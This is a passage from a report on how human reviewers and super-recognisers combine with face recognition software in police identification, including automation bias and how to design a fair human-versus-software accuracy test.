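An examiner paired with the best network did better than two examiners together. Pairing an examiner with either of the two middle networks worked about as well as two examiners, and adding the oldest network did not improve on an examiner alone. Phillips and colleagues report similar results when they combined the software with reviewers and super-recognisers.

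The test had only 20 pairs, so these gains are less certain than they look. The best network alone got 92 of the 96 possible comparisons right, so an examiner could improve on it only by correcting the other four, which could all have come from one awkward pair of photographs.

The gains for super-recognisers also look too large. If judges are equally good and make independent errors, averaging two of them multiplies sensitivity (d') by √2, and averaging three multiplies it by √3. Starting from the median super-recogniser's AUC of 0.83, that gives about 0.91 for two and 0.95 for three, but the observed values were 0.98 and 1.0. Part of the difference is probably because the 13 super-recognisers were not equally good, and a strong partner lifts a weak one. Chance may explain more of it, since the test used only 20 face pairs.

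The 2023 comparison of super-recognisers with open-source networks also found that groups mixing people with networks almost always did better than groups of people alone or networks alone.

### Partners need similar accuracy

Averaging can also reduce accuracy, because a weak partner's errors count as much as a strong partner's judgement. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) worked out when averaging helps, using existing answers from 73 people who had each judged 84 pairs at 30 seconds per pair. The group consisted of 27 facial examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people who had attended a meeting of facial identification specialists. They averaged each person's ratings with the scores of a 2015 network, which had an AUC of 0.947 on these pairs, and compared the result with whichever partner was better alone.

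The closer a person and the network were in accuracy, the more combining them helped. Combining them gave the best results only if their AUCs differed by no more than 0.092. A person with an AUC of 0.855 could therefore still improve the network's results, but most people below that made them worse. Earlier research had found the same pattern in doctors' diagnoses of breast and skin cancer.

When the researchers combined each person's answers with the network's, the average AUC was 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the network alone, and the worst scored 0.874. When they did this only for people within the limit and used the network's answers alone for everyone else, the average rose to 0.969 and no result fell below 0.947.

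They repeated the analysis on the 20 pairs from 2018 and got a limit of 0.188, about twice as wide as before. Combining everybody with the best network gave an average AUC of 0.944, which was worse than the network's 0.958 alone. The median super-recogniser was about 0.13 behind that network, which is inside the limit from the 20 pairs but outside the limit from the 84 pairs.

Forces should therefore not treat 0.092 as a constant. The researchers also chose each limit because it gave the best average on the same answers, which makes selective combination look a little better than it would on new pairs. A force applying the rule would need to know each person's accuracy in advance, and a short test measures that only roughly.

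Some arithmetic shows why there is a limit at all. If two judges' errors are independent and equally spread, their average has a sensitivity of

combined d' = (d' of the first + d' of the second) ÷ √2

This is higher than the better judge's d' only if the weaker judge's d' is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the better judge's. For a network with an AUC of 0.947, the weakest useful partner would have an AUC of about 0.75. The limit measured in the 84-pair test was much higher, at 0.855. This could be explained by people and the network tending to make errors on the same pairs, and a correlation of about 0.37 between their errors would be enough to produce it. On the 20 pairs, the measured limit was 0.77, close to the 0.76 predicted for independent errors.

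The same calculation shows what happens as software improves:

| Software's AUC | Weakest useful partner, independent errors | Weakest useful partner, errors correlated at 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

As software improves, fewer people can add to its accuracy. Two commercial programs made no mistakes on the hard frontal pairs in the 2023 cross-race test, so nobody could have improved on their results. But the relevant accuracy is accuracy on the images in the case. A program that is nearly perfect on mugshots may be much less accurate on a frame from a doorbell camera, and a super-recogniser might be close enough to its accuracy there to help. A person's usefulness can also vary between faces, since someone who is poor at matching faces from another ethnic group may improve the result for one suspect and worsen it for the next.

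The limit also depends on giving the person and the software equal weight. Suppose software with an AUC of 0.999 is paired with a person whose AUC is 0.88, and their errors are independent. A plain average of their scores lowers the AUC to about 0.9987. Weighting each score by its source's d' raises the AUC to about 0.9995, which roughly halves the software's errors. A force would need reliable measurements of both the person and the software to set those weights, and overlapping errors would shrink the gain.

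### When the reviewer sees the answer first

Reviewers who know the software's answer no longer give an independent judgement. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured this effect in 343 volunteers, who rated 12 difficult pairs of faces. For 223 of the volunteers, each pair was labelled "same person" or "different people", and they believed the label was the decision of a computer or of another person. About half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the rest saw it labelled "different people", so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

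| Label | Same-person pairs recognised | False match rate | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

The labels changed how alike two faces had to look before volunteers answered "same". They did not make volunteers noticeably worse at telling faces apart, since the differences in d' were small enough to be chance. Labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

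This weakens the reviewer's agreement as evidence. The likelihood ratio for a "same" answer was 0.70 ÷ 0.19 = 3.7 when volunteers saw no label and 0.72 ÷ 0.25 = 2.9 when they saw a "same person" label. An officer who treats the reviewer's agreement as separate confirmation of the software's match therefore counts part of the software's answer twice.

In Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (2022), people did better with the help of accurate simulated software than without it, but never as well as the software alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its mistakes, even when it was wrong only on pairs that more than 89% of people normally get right. Adding a human reviewer to highly accurate software may therefore make a police force's final decisions less accurate, even though the reviewer appears to be a safeguard.

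Working conditions can strengthen the software's influence. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on the software when they are short of time, and *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found a stronger influence when faces were masked. Telling people to disregard the software may not remove its influence. In an early experiment described in the time-pressure paper, participants followed the on-screen answers despite being told to ignore them.

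### Do similarity percentages mislead reviewers?

The Italian police search system, SARI, compares a probe image with more than 10 million others and always returns 50 candidates, ranked by similarity and each with a percentage. Supervisors sometimes tell operators to disregard the percentages.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) imitated the system with 180 untrained people. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50. They could click on any candidate to see it beside the target. Half of the lists did not contain the target. Some participants saw no similarity percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them. The researchers also varied whether the candidates appeared in a grid, four at a time or one by one.

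The percentages had no statistically significant effect on accuracy overall, but the layout did. People answered correctly 67% of the time with the grid and about 57% with the other two layouts. When the target was absent, they wrongly picked somebody from 28% of the lists with the grid, compared with about 40% with the others.

The instruction to ignore the percentages backfired when people saw candidates one by one. Those given this instruction opened about 47 side-by-side comparisons over the ten lists, compared with 27 for those who saw no percentages, but were no more accurate. They wrongly picked someone from 52% of the lists without the target, compared with 24% for those who saw no percentages. This difference is uncertain because each combination of layout and instruction had only 20 people, and the statistical test for such a pattern fell just short of significance.

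The study does not show that percentages are harmless, because it had too few participants to detect a modest effect and none was a police officer. Removing the percentages would not make SARI's operators independent of the software, which would still list the most similar face first.

### Other people's opinions and details of the case

Reviewers may also know things about a candidate that have nothing to do with the face. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a perpetrator's face with three candidates. In one search, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score, and in another, personal details, some of which suggested guilt. Participants thought the candidate with the high score or the incriminating details looked most like the perpetrator, and they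 most often misidentified the one with the incriminating details.

Another person's verdict has a similar effect. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* by Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), 195 people watched short clips in the style of security footage. After each clip, they read that a super-recogniser had matched the next face to it, rejected the match or not seen it. When the face belonged to somebody else, people wrongly accepted it about 24% of the time if told that a super-recogniser had matched it, and 17% if told that one had rejected it. These false match rates are almost the same as those Howard and colleagues found with their labels, although this task relied on memory.

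A force that sends a super-recogniser's match to a second officer for checking should therefore hide the first verdict. Curley and colleagues recommend a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the security footage and writes down the visible features, such as the shape of the nose, and only then sees the suspect's photograph, with limited chances to revise the notes. This order stops a clear photograph from shaping what the examiner sees in a blurred frame. A second examiner repeats the process without knowing the first result. Examiners will still know that a search produced the suspect, unless they also compare faces that did not come from a search.

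### Do people and software fail on the same faces?

However a reviewer and the software work together, the reviewer can correct the software only on pairs that the reviewer gets right. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, ran two open-source networks on 5,460 pairs and found 363 that at least one network got wrong (237 missed matches and 126 false matches). Three volunteers judged each of these pairs, along with 180 that both networks had got right, without seeing the software's answers. The researchers averaged the three responses for each pair.

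The volunteers wrongly accepted only 4.8% of the 126 false matches. But they judged about 30% of the pairs that showed the same person to be different people, and these errors were concentrated on pairs that the networks had also missed. People in this test could therefore correct the software's false matches much better than its misses.

The 2023 comparison found a similar split. People and networks tended to agree on which same-person pairs looked most alike, but pairs of strangers that the networks rated as more alike tended to look less alike to people.

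But a police reviewer should not expect to catch 95% of false matches. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted up to 21% of the lookalikes that commercial products supplied. In the 2025 study, volunteers thought some of the falsely matched people differed in sex or ethnic appearance, which makes a false match easy to reject. The commercial products' closest lookalikes are much more like the faces on a police candidate list.

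Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested where human checking helps most, by simulating a review that started with the pairs whose software scores were least certain. Checking 10% of the pairs raised accuracy from 93.5% by about three percentage points, and prioritising pairs on which the two networks gave different answers helped further. This would be a sensible use of reviewers' time when software makes many uncertain decisions. It would not protect an innocent person whose photograph scores very high after a search of millions, because that match would count as certain and the reviewer would reach it last. The two networks were trained on the same photographs, so comparing programs with different training might help more.

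### What super-recognisers add to the software

Researchers have tested super-recognisers together with software only in the 2018 and 2023 comparisons, which averaged their independent judgements. Both used short tests of fairly good photographs and found the combination more accurate than people alone.

Much less evidence exists on how super-recognisers perform when they see the software's answer first. In July 2026, Ramon and Vowels wrote that this performance "remains largely uninvestigated" and that nobody had used authentic police images to test whether super-recognisers improve on the software's results.

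The study by Curley and colleagues cannot fill this gap. People who scored higher on the long Cambridge Face Memory Test were no better at resisting the supposed super-recogniser's verdict, but only one of the 195 participants met the study's threshold for a super-recogniser. The scores also did not predict overall accuracy on the clips, so the test may not have measured the skill the task needed.

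Wrong software matches may mislead super-recognisers more easily than facial examiners. In the 2023 comparison, super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same" and examiners did not. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident matches of two different people, a mistake that no examiner made. A software match also pushes reviewers towards "same", so super-recognisers checking a candidate list might accept more lookalikes than they would in a test without software. Their greater skill could outweigh that push, and only an experiment that showed them wrong software matches could settle which effect is larger.

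## How should a fair comparison be designed?

A useful experiment on super-recognisers and software starts with a decision that a police force has to make. Suppose a force searches frames from security cameras against its custody photographs. The software returns 200 candidates per search, and ordinary reviewers decide which to pass to an investigator. The force has identified 20 super-recognisers and wants to know whether they should check the candidates instead, and whether a software threshold alone would do as well as either group.

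No single standard covers a test that compares people with software. The international standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), explains how to measure software, and a new version is in draft. But Edakoth and colleagues point out that this series of standards does not cover people who review the software's results. To test people, a force has to borrow from guidance that psychologists and computer scientists wrote for other tasks, such as recognising objects.

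### Decide what the result is for

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a person or machine is capable of (competence) from what they do under particular conditions (performance). Experiments that require no control of the hands show that infants know objects fall, even though they drop their toys. Machines can also fail for superficial reasons. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide what an AI model can do.

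Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: put the machine under human limits, put people under the machine's limits, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. A scientist who studies how people see faces might use all three to remove every difference between the two sides. A police force needs to know how well each side performs, so it should keep the differences that exist at work and remove those that only the test creates. Its reviewers can see a suspect's hair and build, so the test should show these too. A two-second limit on each pair would penalise reviewers, who have no such limit at work.

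Human reviewers cannot search a gallery of millions, so the test covers the step that both people and software can do. They compare a probe image with one candidate and decide whether the candidate should go to the investigator. Before collecting any images, the force writes down this decision, the options it is choosing between and the errors it will count. It also states how much worse it would have to consider a false match than a miss before it changed its choice.

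### Use cases that a face match did not solve

The force takes one probe from each of 500 closed cases. It must know who is in each image from evidence other than a face match by software or a person. Suppose 100 culprits had custody photographs and the software would have found 80 of them. If the force tests only cases that a face search solved, the test will include only those 80, and the software's miss rate will be zero instead of 20%. A super-recogniser who could have recognised some of the other 20 gets no credit. Testing only cases that super-recognisers solved would favour them in the same way. ISO/IEC warns testers about the related mistake of correcting wrong identity labels by relying only on the software they are testing.

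Good evidence links the person in the frame to a name. For example, officers may have arrested the thief at the scene, or the camera may have filmed him leaving blood that contained his DNA. A fingerprint elsewhere in the shop proves only that its owner visited the shop. A confession does not qualify if a face match led police to the suspect, because without that match the case would not be in the test.

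Cases solved without a face match may differ from the rest, for example because more of them come from shops with guards and good cameras. The force can correct for such differences by weighting the test cases, but only if it has recorded them. If blurred frames make up 40% of its searches but only 20% of its test cases, each blurred case counts double (40 ÷ 20) and each of the others counts 0.75 (60 ÷ 80).

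Each same-person pair combines the probe with the culprit's most recent custody photograph from before the crime. The photograph from his arrest for that crime would make the test too easy, since he would look much as he did on camera, and police would not have had it while searching for him. ISO/IEC requires the time between the two images to suit the real use, because people's appearance changes. In the example, 250 of the 500 culprits have an earlier photograph, giving 250 same-person pairs. If the software would have left a culprit off the list of 200, he counts as a miss for all three options, because no reviewer would have seen him.

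To get different-person pairs, the force removes each culprit's photographs from a copy of the gallery and runs the 500 searches. None of the 200 candidates on each list is now the culprit, which gives 100,000 different-person pairs of the kind that reviewers see. The gallery may hold a culprit under a second name, so the force should compare the culprit's fingerprints with those of the highest-scoring candidates.

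The force also needs rules for discarding images. ISO/IEC allows testers to discard an image only under criteria set in advance, and requires them to report how many they discarded. If the software cannot find a face in a frame that a reviewer would have had to work with, that counts as a miss.

### Fix what each side sees, and for how long

Viewing conditions can determine whether people or software score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only six did. Kang and colleagues recommend the second arrangement as the standard for human baselines, with zooming allowed when a question depends on fine detail. Researchers seldom report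 such conditions. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit.

In the police test, reviewers and software receive the same original files. Reviewers see the whole frame at full resolution, on their usual screens and with their usual tools. They have no time limit for each pair, but the force's records show that they spend about 30 seconds on a candidate, so it plans sessions around that figure. The force hides case details from reviewers, along with the software's ranking and scores, which can sway them. If the test shows that independent judgements are worth having, the force can also hide the ranking and scores in routine work.

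Unlike software, people tire. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to limit fatigue unless they want to measure it, to show the trials in random order and to run a small pilot study first. In the example, each person needs 12.5 hours to judge 1,500 pairs, so the force spreads the work over 15 sessions of 50 minutes.

How researchers choose the images matters as much as how they show them. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, re-examined an experiment in which researchers had cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The share of people who recognised the object fell by 71 percentage points between the smallest version people could recognise and the next one down. Machine accuracy fell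 by only 14 points over the same step, and the original researchers concluded that machines lacked something essential to human vision. When Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure using the smallest versions a neural network could recognise, the network's score fell by 99 points.

The software selects the lookalikes in the police test because it also selects them in real searches. To compare two products, the force would have to build lists of lookalikes with each, so that neither was tested only on its own mistakes.

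### Choose the people before the test

To avoid reporting lucky scores, the force selects its 20 super-recognisers using tests separate from the comparison, fixes the list, and then counts everyone's results, including poor ones. It draws 20 ordinary reviewers at random from the staff who check candidates, since volunteers tend to be better than average. Cowley and colleagues add that nobody on the research team should take part.

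*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education for general comparisons with AI. Using this sample would show the force how its software compares with the public, but members of the public do not check the force's candidate lists.

Some reviewers will know some of the faces because they have arrested or interviewed the person. After each pair, the force asks reviewers whether they recognised either face and leaves out the answers of those who did, under a rule set in advance. The software needs a similar check. ISO/IEC bars testers from including people whose images were used to develop or tune the system. The force therefore uses crimes committed after the vendor released that version of the software, and asks the vendor to confirm in writing that it has not used the force's custody photographs.

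### Collect graded answers and fix the thresholds

For each pair, reviewers give a rating on a seven-point scale like the one in the 2018 comparison and say whether they would pass the candidate to the investigator. The software gives a similarity score and whether that score is above the threshold.

Medical researchers already collect both graded scores and yes-or-no decisions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, each reader scored every case and decided whether to recall the patient. The scores measure skill at every threshold, and the decisions show what would happen in practice.

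The force chooses the software's threshold before the test, using other images. If it chose afterwards, it could pick whichever threshold happened to work best on these 500 cases. Before the test, it also decides which ratings count as "same" and publishes its analysis plan. Ramon and Vowels, for example, state that they did not register a plan for the Berlin study.

The plan should not make AUC the main result. ISO/IEC advises against such single-number summaries unless they account for factors like the consequences of each type of error.

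### When nobody can judge 100,000 pairs

The software can score all 100,000 different-person pairs, but one person would need about 104 eight-hour days to judge them, so people have to judge a sample. A simple random sample would waste most of their time on obvious mismatches.

The force instead sorts the pairs into three bands by similarity score and samples the hardest band most heavily. Edakoth and colleagues' bands, which they based on false match rates, are one way to draw the boundaries. Oversampling makes people look worse than they are, so the force gives each error a weight, which is the inverse of the sampling rate. An error on a pair from a band where it sampled one pair in 20 stands for 20 errors in the full set:

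estimated false match rate = sum of (1 ÷ sampling rate) for every wrong "same" answer ÷ number of different-person pairs in the full set

Here are invented results for one super-recogniser:

| Band | Pairs in full set | Pairs judged | Sampling rate | Wrong "same" answers | Weight | Estimated errors in full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 2 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Fairly alike | 9,000 | 450 | 1 in 20 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
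| Least alike | 90,000 | 300 | 1 in 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,250 | | 69 | | 300 |

The estimated false match rate is 300 ÷ 100,000 = 0.3%. Without the weights, it would be 69 ÷ 1,250 = 5.5%, about 18 times too high.

This method is weakest in the bottom row. If the super-recogniser had clicked the wrong button on one obvious mismatch, it would have counted as 300 errors and doubled the estimate to 0.6%. The force can reduce the problem by giving everyone the same hard pairs but different easy ones. Together, the 20 super-recognisers then judge 6,000 of the 90,000 easy pairs, or one in 15, so a slip adds only 15 errors to the group's estimate. The test can also require people to note which features look alike before answering "same", as London's police already do at work.

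Weighting works only if every pair had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If researchers pick the hard pairs by eye or leave out the easy band, weighting cannot recover the rate for the full set.

Medical researchers divide the work similarly. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, a study of breast screening, radiologists read a deliberately selected set of scans, while the researchers scored the AI on the full collections those scans came from. Only 14 of the 28 radiologists finished, so a police force should recruit more people than it needs.

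### Give both sides the same false match rate

The weighted rate also allows a comparison that does not depend on what each error costs. The force moves the software's threshold until the software wrongly accepts the same share of the 100,000 pairs as the people do, and then compares the misses. It does this separately for each group of people:

| Group | False match rate, people and software | Misses by people | Misses by software |
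|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 0.3% | 20% | 16% |
| Ordinary reviewers | 1.2% | 28% | 10% |

In these invented results, the software is 18 points ahead of ordinary reviewers but only four points ahead of super-recognisers. At their false match rates, ordinary reviewers checking 200 candidates per search would pass on an average of 2.4 wrong people, and super-recognisers 0.6.

A person's tendency to answer "same" matters less in this comparison, because the force sets the software's threshold to match it. The threshold depends on people's answers, so the force cannot fix it in advance, but it can fix the rule for setting it.

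The result applies only near the people's false match rates. A force that runs its software at one false match in 100,000 learns little from a comparison at one in 300, because the ranking of people and software can reverse as the threshold rises. The force should therefore also report the software's accuracy at the threshold it chose before the test. Because the people's false match rate is an estimate, the force should repeat the comparison at the top and bottom of that rate's plausible range.

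### Treat both people and pairs as samples

Twenty super-recognisers who each judge 250 same-person pairs give 5,000 answers. If 20% are misses and the force treats all 5,000 answers as independent, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.1 points. That is far too narrow, because the force wants to know how super-recognisers in general would do on future cases, and the miss rate might be different with another 20 people or another 250 pairs.

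Radiology researchers have the same problem when several doctors read the same scans, and they call the solution **multi-reader, multi-case analysis**. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has four to ten radiologists, with between 25 and 100 diseased cases and a similar number of healthy ones. The analysis splits the uncertainty into separate parts:

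variance of the group's average = variance between people ÷ number of people + variance between pairs ÷ number of pairs + remaining variance ÷ number of answers

Suppose the true miss rates of individual super-recognisers have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the difficulty of individual pairs has a standard deviation of 25 points. The variance of a single answer is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Taking away 0.08² = 0.0064 for people and 0.25² = 0.0625 for pairs leaves 0.0911. The variance of the average is then:

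0.0064 ÷ 20 + 0.0625 ÷ 250 + 0.0911 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00059

The square root is 2.4 points, so the margin of error is about ±4.8 points, more than four times the first figure. Testing the same 20 people on an unlimited number of pairs would reduce it only to ±3.5, and testing an unlimited number of people on the same 250 pairs would reduce it only to ±3.1. A force that wants a precise answer therefore needs both more people and more pairs.

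The software's 16% miss rate isn't affected by differences between people, but it is still uncertain because it comes from only 250 pairs. Testing people and software on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because a hard set raises both miss rates. If the pairs that people find hard are also fairly hard for the software (a correlation of 0.5), the software's four-point lead over the super-recognisers has a margin of error of about ±5.4 points, compared with ±6.6 if each side had different pairs. With either margin, the software could be well ahead or slightly behind. Its 18-point lead over ordinary reviewers is far too large to be due to chance.

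Measures such as AUC need another step because they can't be calculated for a single pair. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, which recalculates each reader's AUC with one case left out at a time. The change in AUC shows how much that case contributed, and an analysis of variance then separates differences between readers from differences between cases. The analysis treats readers and cases as random samples, but a police force should treat its software as fixed, because the result applies only to the version it tested.

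The different-person pairs need extra care because all 200 candidates on a list share one probe, so a badly lit probe affects the whole list. The force can allow for this by resampling. It draws 500 probes at random from its 500, allowing repeats, draws 20 people from its 20 in the same way, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty from both people and probes.

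ISO/IEC gives a quick way to check whether a test is large enough, the **rule of 30**. To be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, testers need at least 30 errors. If the software misses 16% of 250 same-person pairs, it makes 40 errors, which is enough. Getting within 10% would take 260 errors, or about 1,600 pairs. According to the standard, such rules overstate confidence because they ignore differences between the people in the images.

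### Report errors by group

The force reports both error rates separately for each combination of sex and ethnic group in the images, and also by age. Error rates for small groups are imprecise. If only 25 of the 250 same-person pairs show Black women, the software could recognise all of them and still have a true miss rate of about 11%. The force can include extra cases from smaller groups and use the same inverse weights to stop the extra cases distorting the overall figures.

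The usual graph for biometric systems plots the false match rate against the miss rate, which can hide differences between groups. Two groups may lie on the same curve even though one needs a much higher threshold to reach the same false match rate. Police normally use one threshold for everyone, so ISO/IEC recommends plotting each error rate against the threshold, with a separate line for each group.

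The force should also publish the spread of scores within each group, because it will be assigning work to particular people. It should report how many people dropped out as well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test and how that version differed from the AI one. In the police example, the main difference is that people judged a weighted sample while the software scored everything.

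### Objections

The test takes 500 hours of reviewers' time (40 people at 12.5 hours each), and somebody has to check the evidence of identity in 500 cases. But the force can halve the reviewers' hours with almost no loss of precision. If each person judges a random half of the same-person pairs, and ten super-recognisers still see each pair, the margin of error on the group's miss rate stays at about ±4.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited numbers of people and pairs. The force can divide the hard different-person pairs in the same way. Forces that use the same software and similar cameras could also share one test. The cases remain useful when the vendor updates the software, although people would have to judge the new version's lookalikes.

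Privacy is a harder problem because custody galleries include people who were never convicted, and none of the people pictured agreed to take part in an experiment. The force should use only photographs it is entitled to keep, and the test should run on its own computers, with researchers working on site, so that no image leaves the building. The Berlin police study, which kept its images private but published the scores, shows that this can work but has drawbacks. According to Ramon and Vowels, officers had a month after each stage to withdraw and have their data deleted. The rule that kept the weakest performers out of the police test came from an agreement with the force's data protection officer. A force should negotiate such terms before it designs the test, because they can change who is in the sample. Outsiders still cannot inspect the pairs for mistakes, so an independent laboratory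 with permission to see them should check a random selection.

People may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. In the example, one pair in six shows the same person, while at work at most one candidate in 200 is the culprit. A wrong answer on the test also doesn't lead to an arrest. Some officers may take more care than usual. Ramon and Vowels suggest that Berlin officers may have tried harder on the tests that looked like police work. Matching the false match rates removes much of the effect of a tendency to answer "same" or "different", but it doesn't correct for changes in effort.

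Forensic laboratories have a partial answer. Many take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them case-like material to which it knows the answers, and some hide test items among ordinary work without telling examiners which they are. The force could also hide test items. Five hidden candidates a week per person would give about 250 answers each in a year, or 5,000 from the 20 super-recognisers. If they miss a much larger share of matches in the hidden test than in the open one, the open test overstated their accuracy. A supervisor who knows which items are planted must stop any resulting report before it reaches an investigator, because the wrong candidates are real people who could otherwise come under suspicion.
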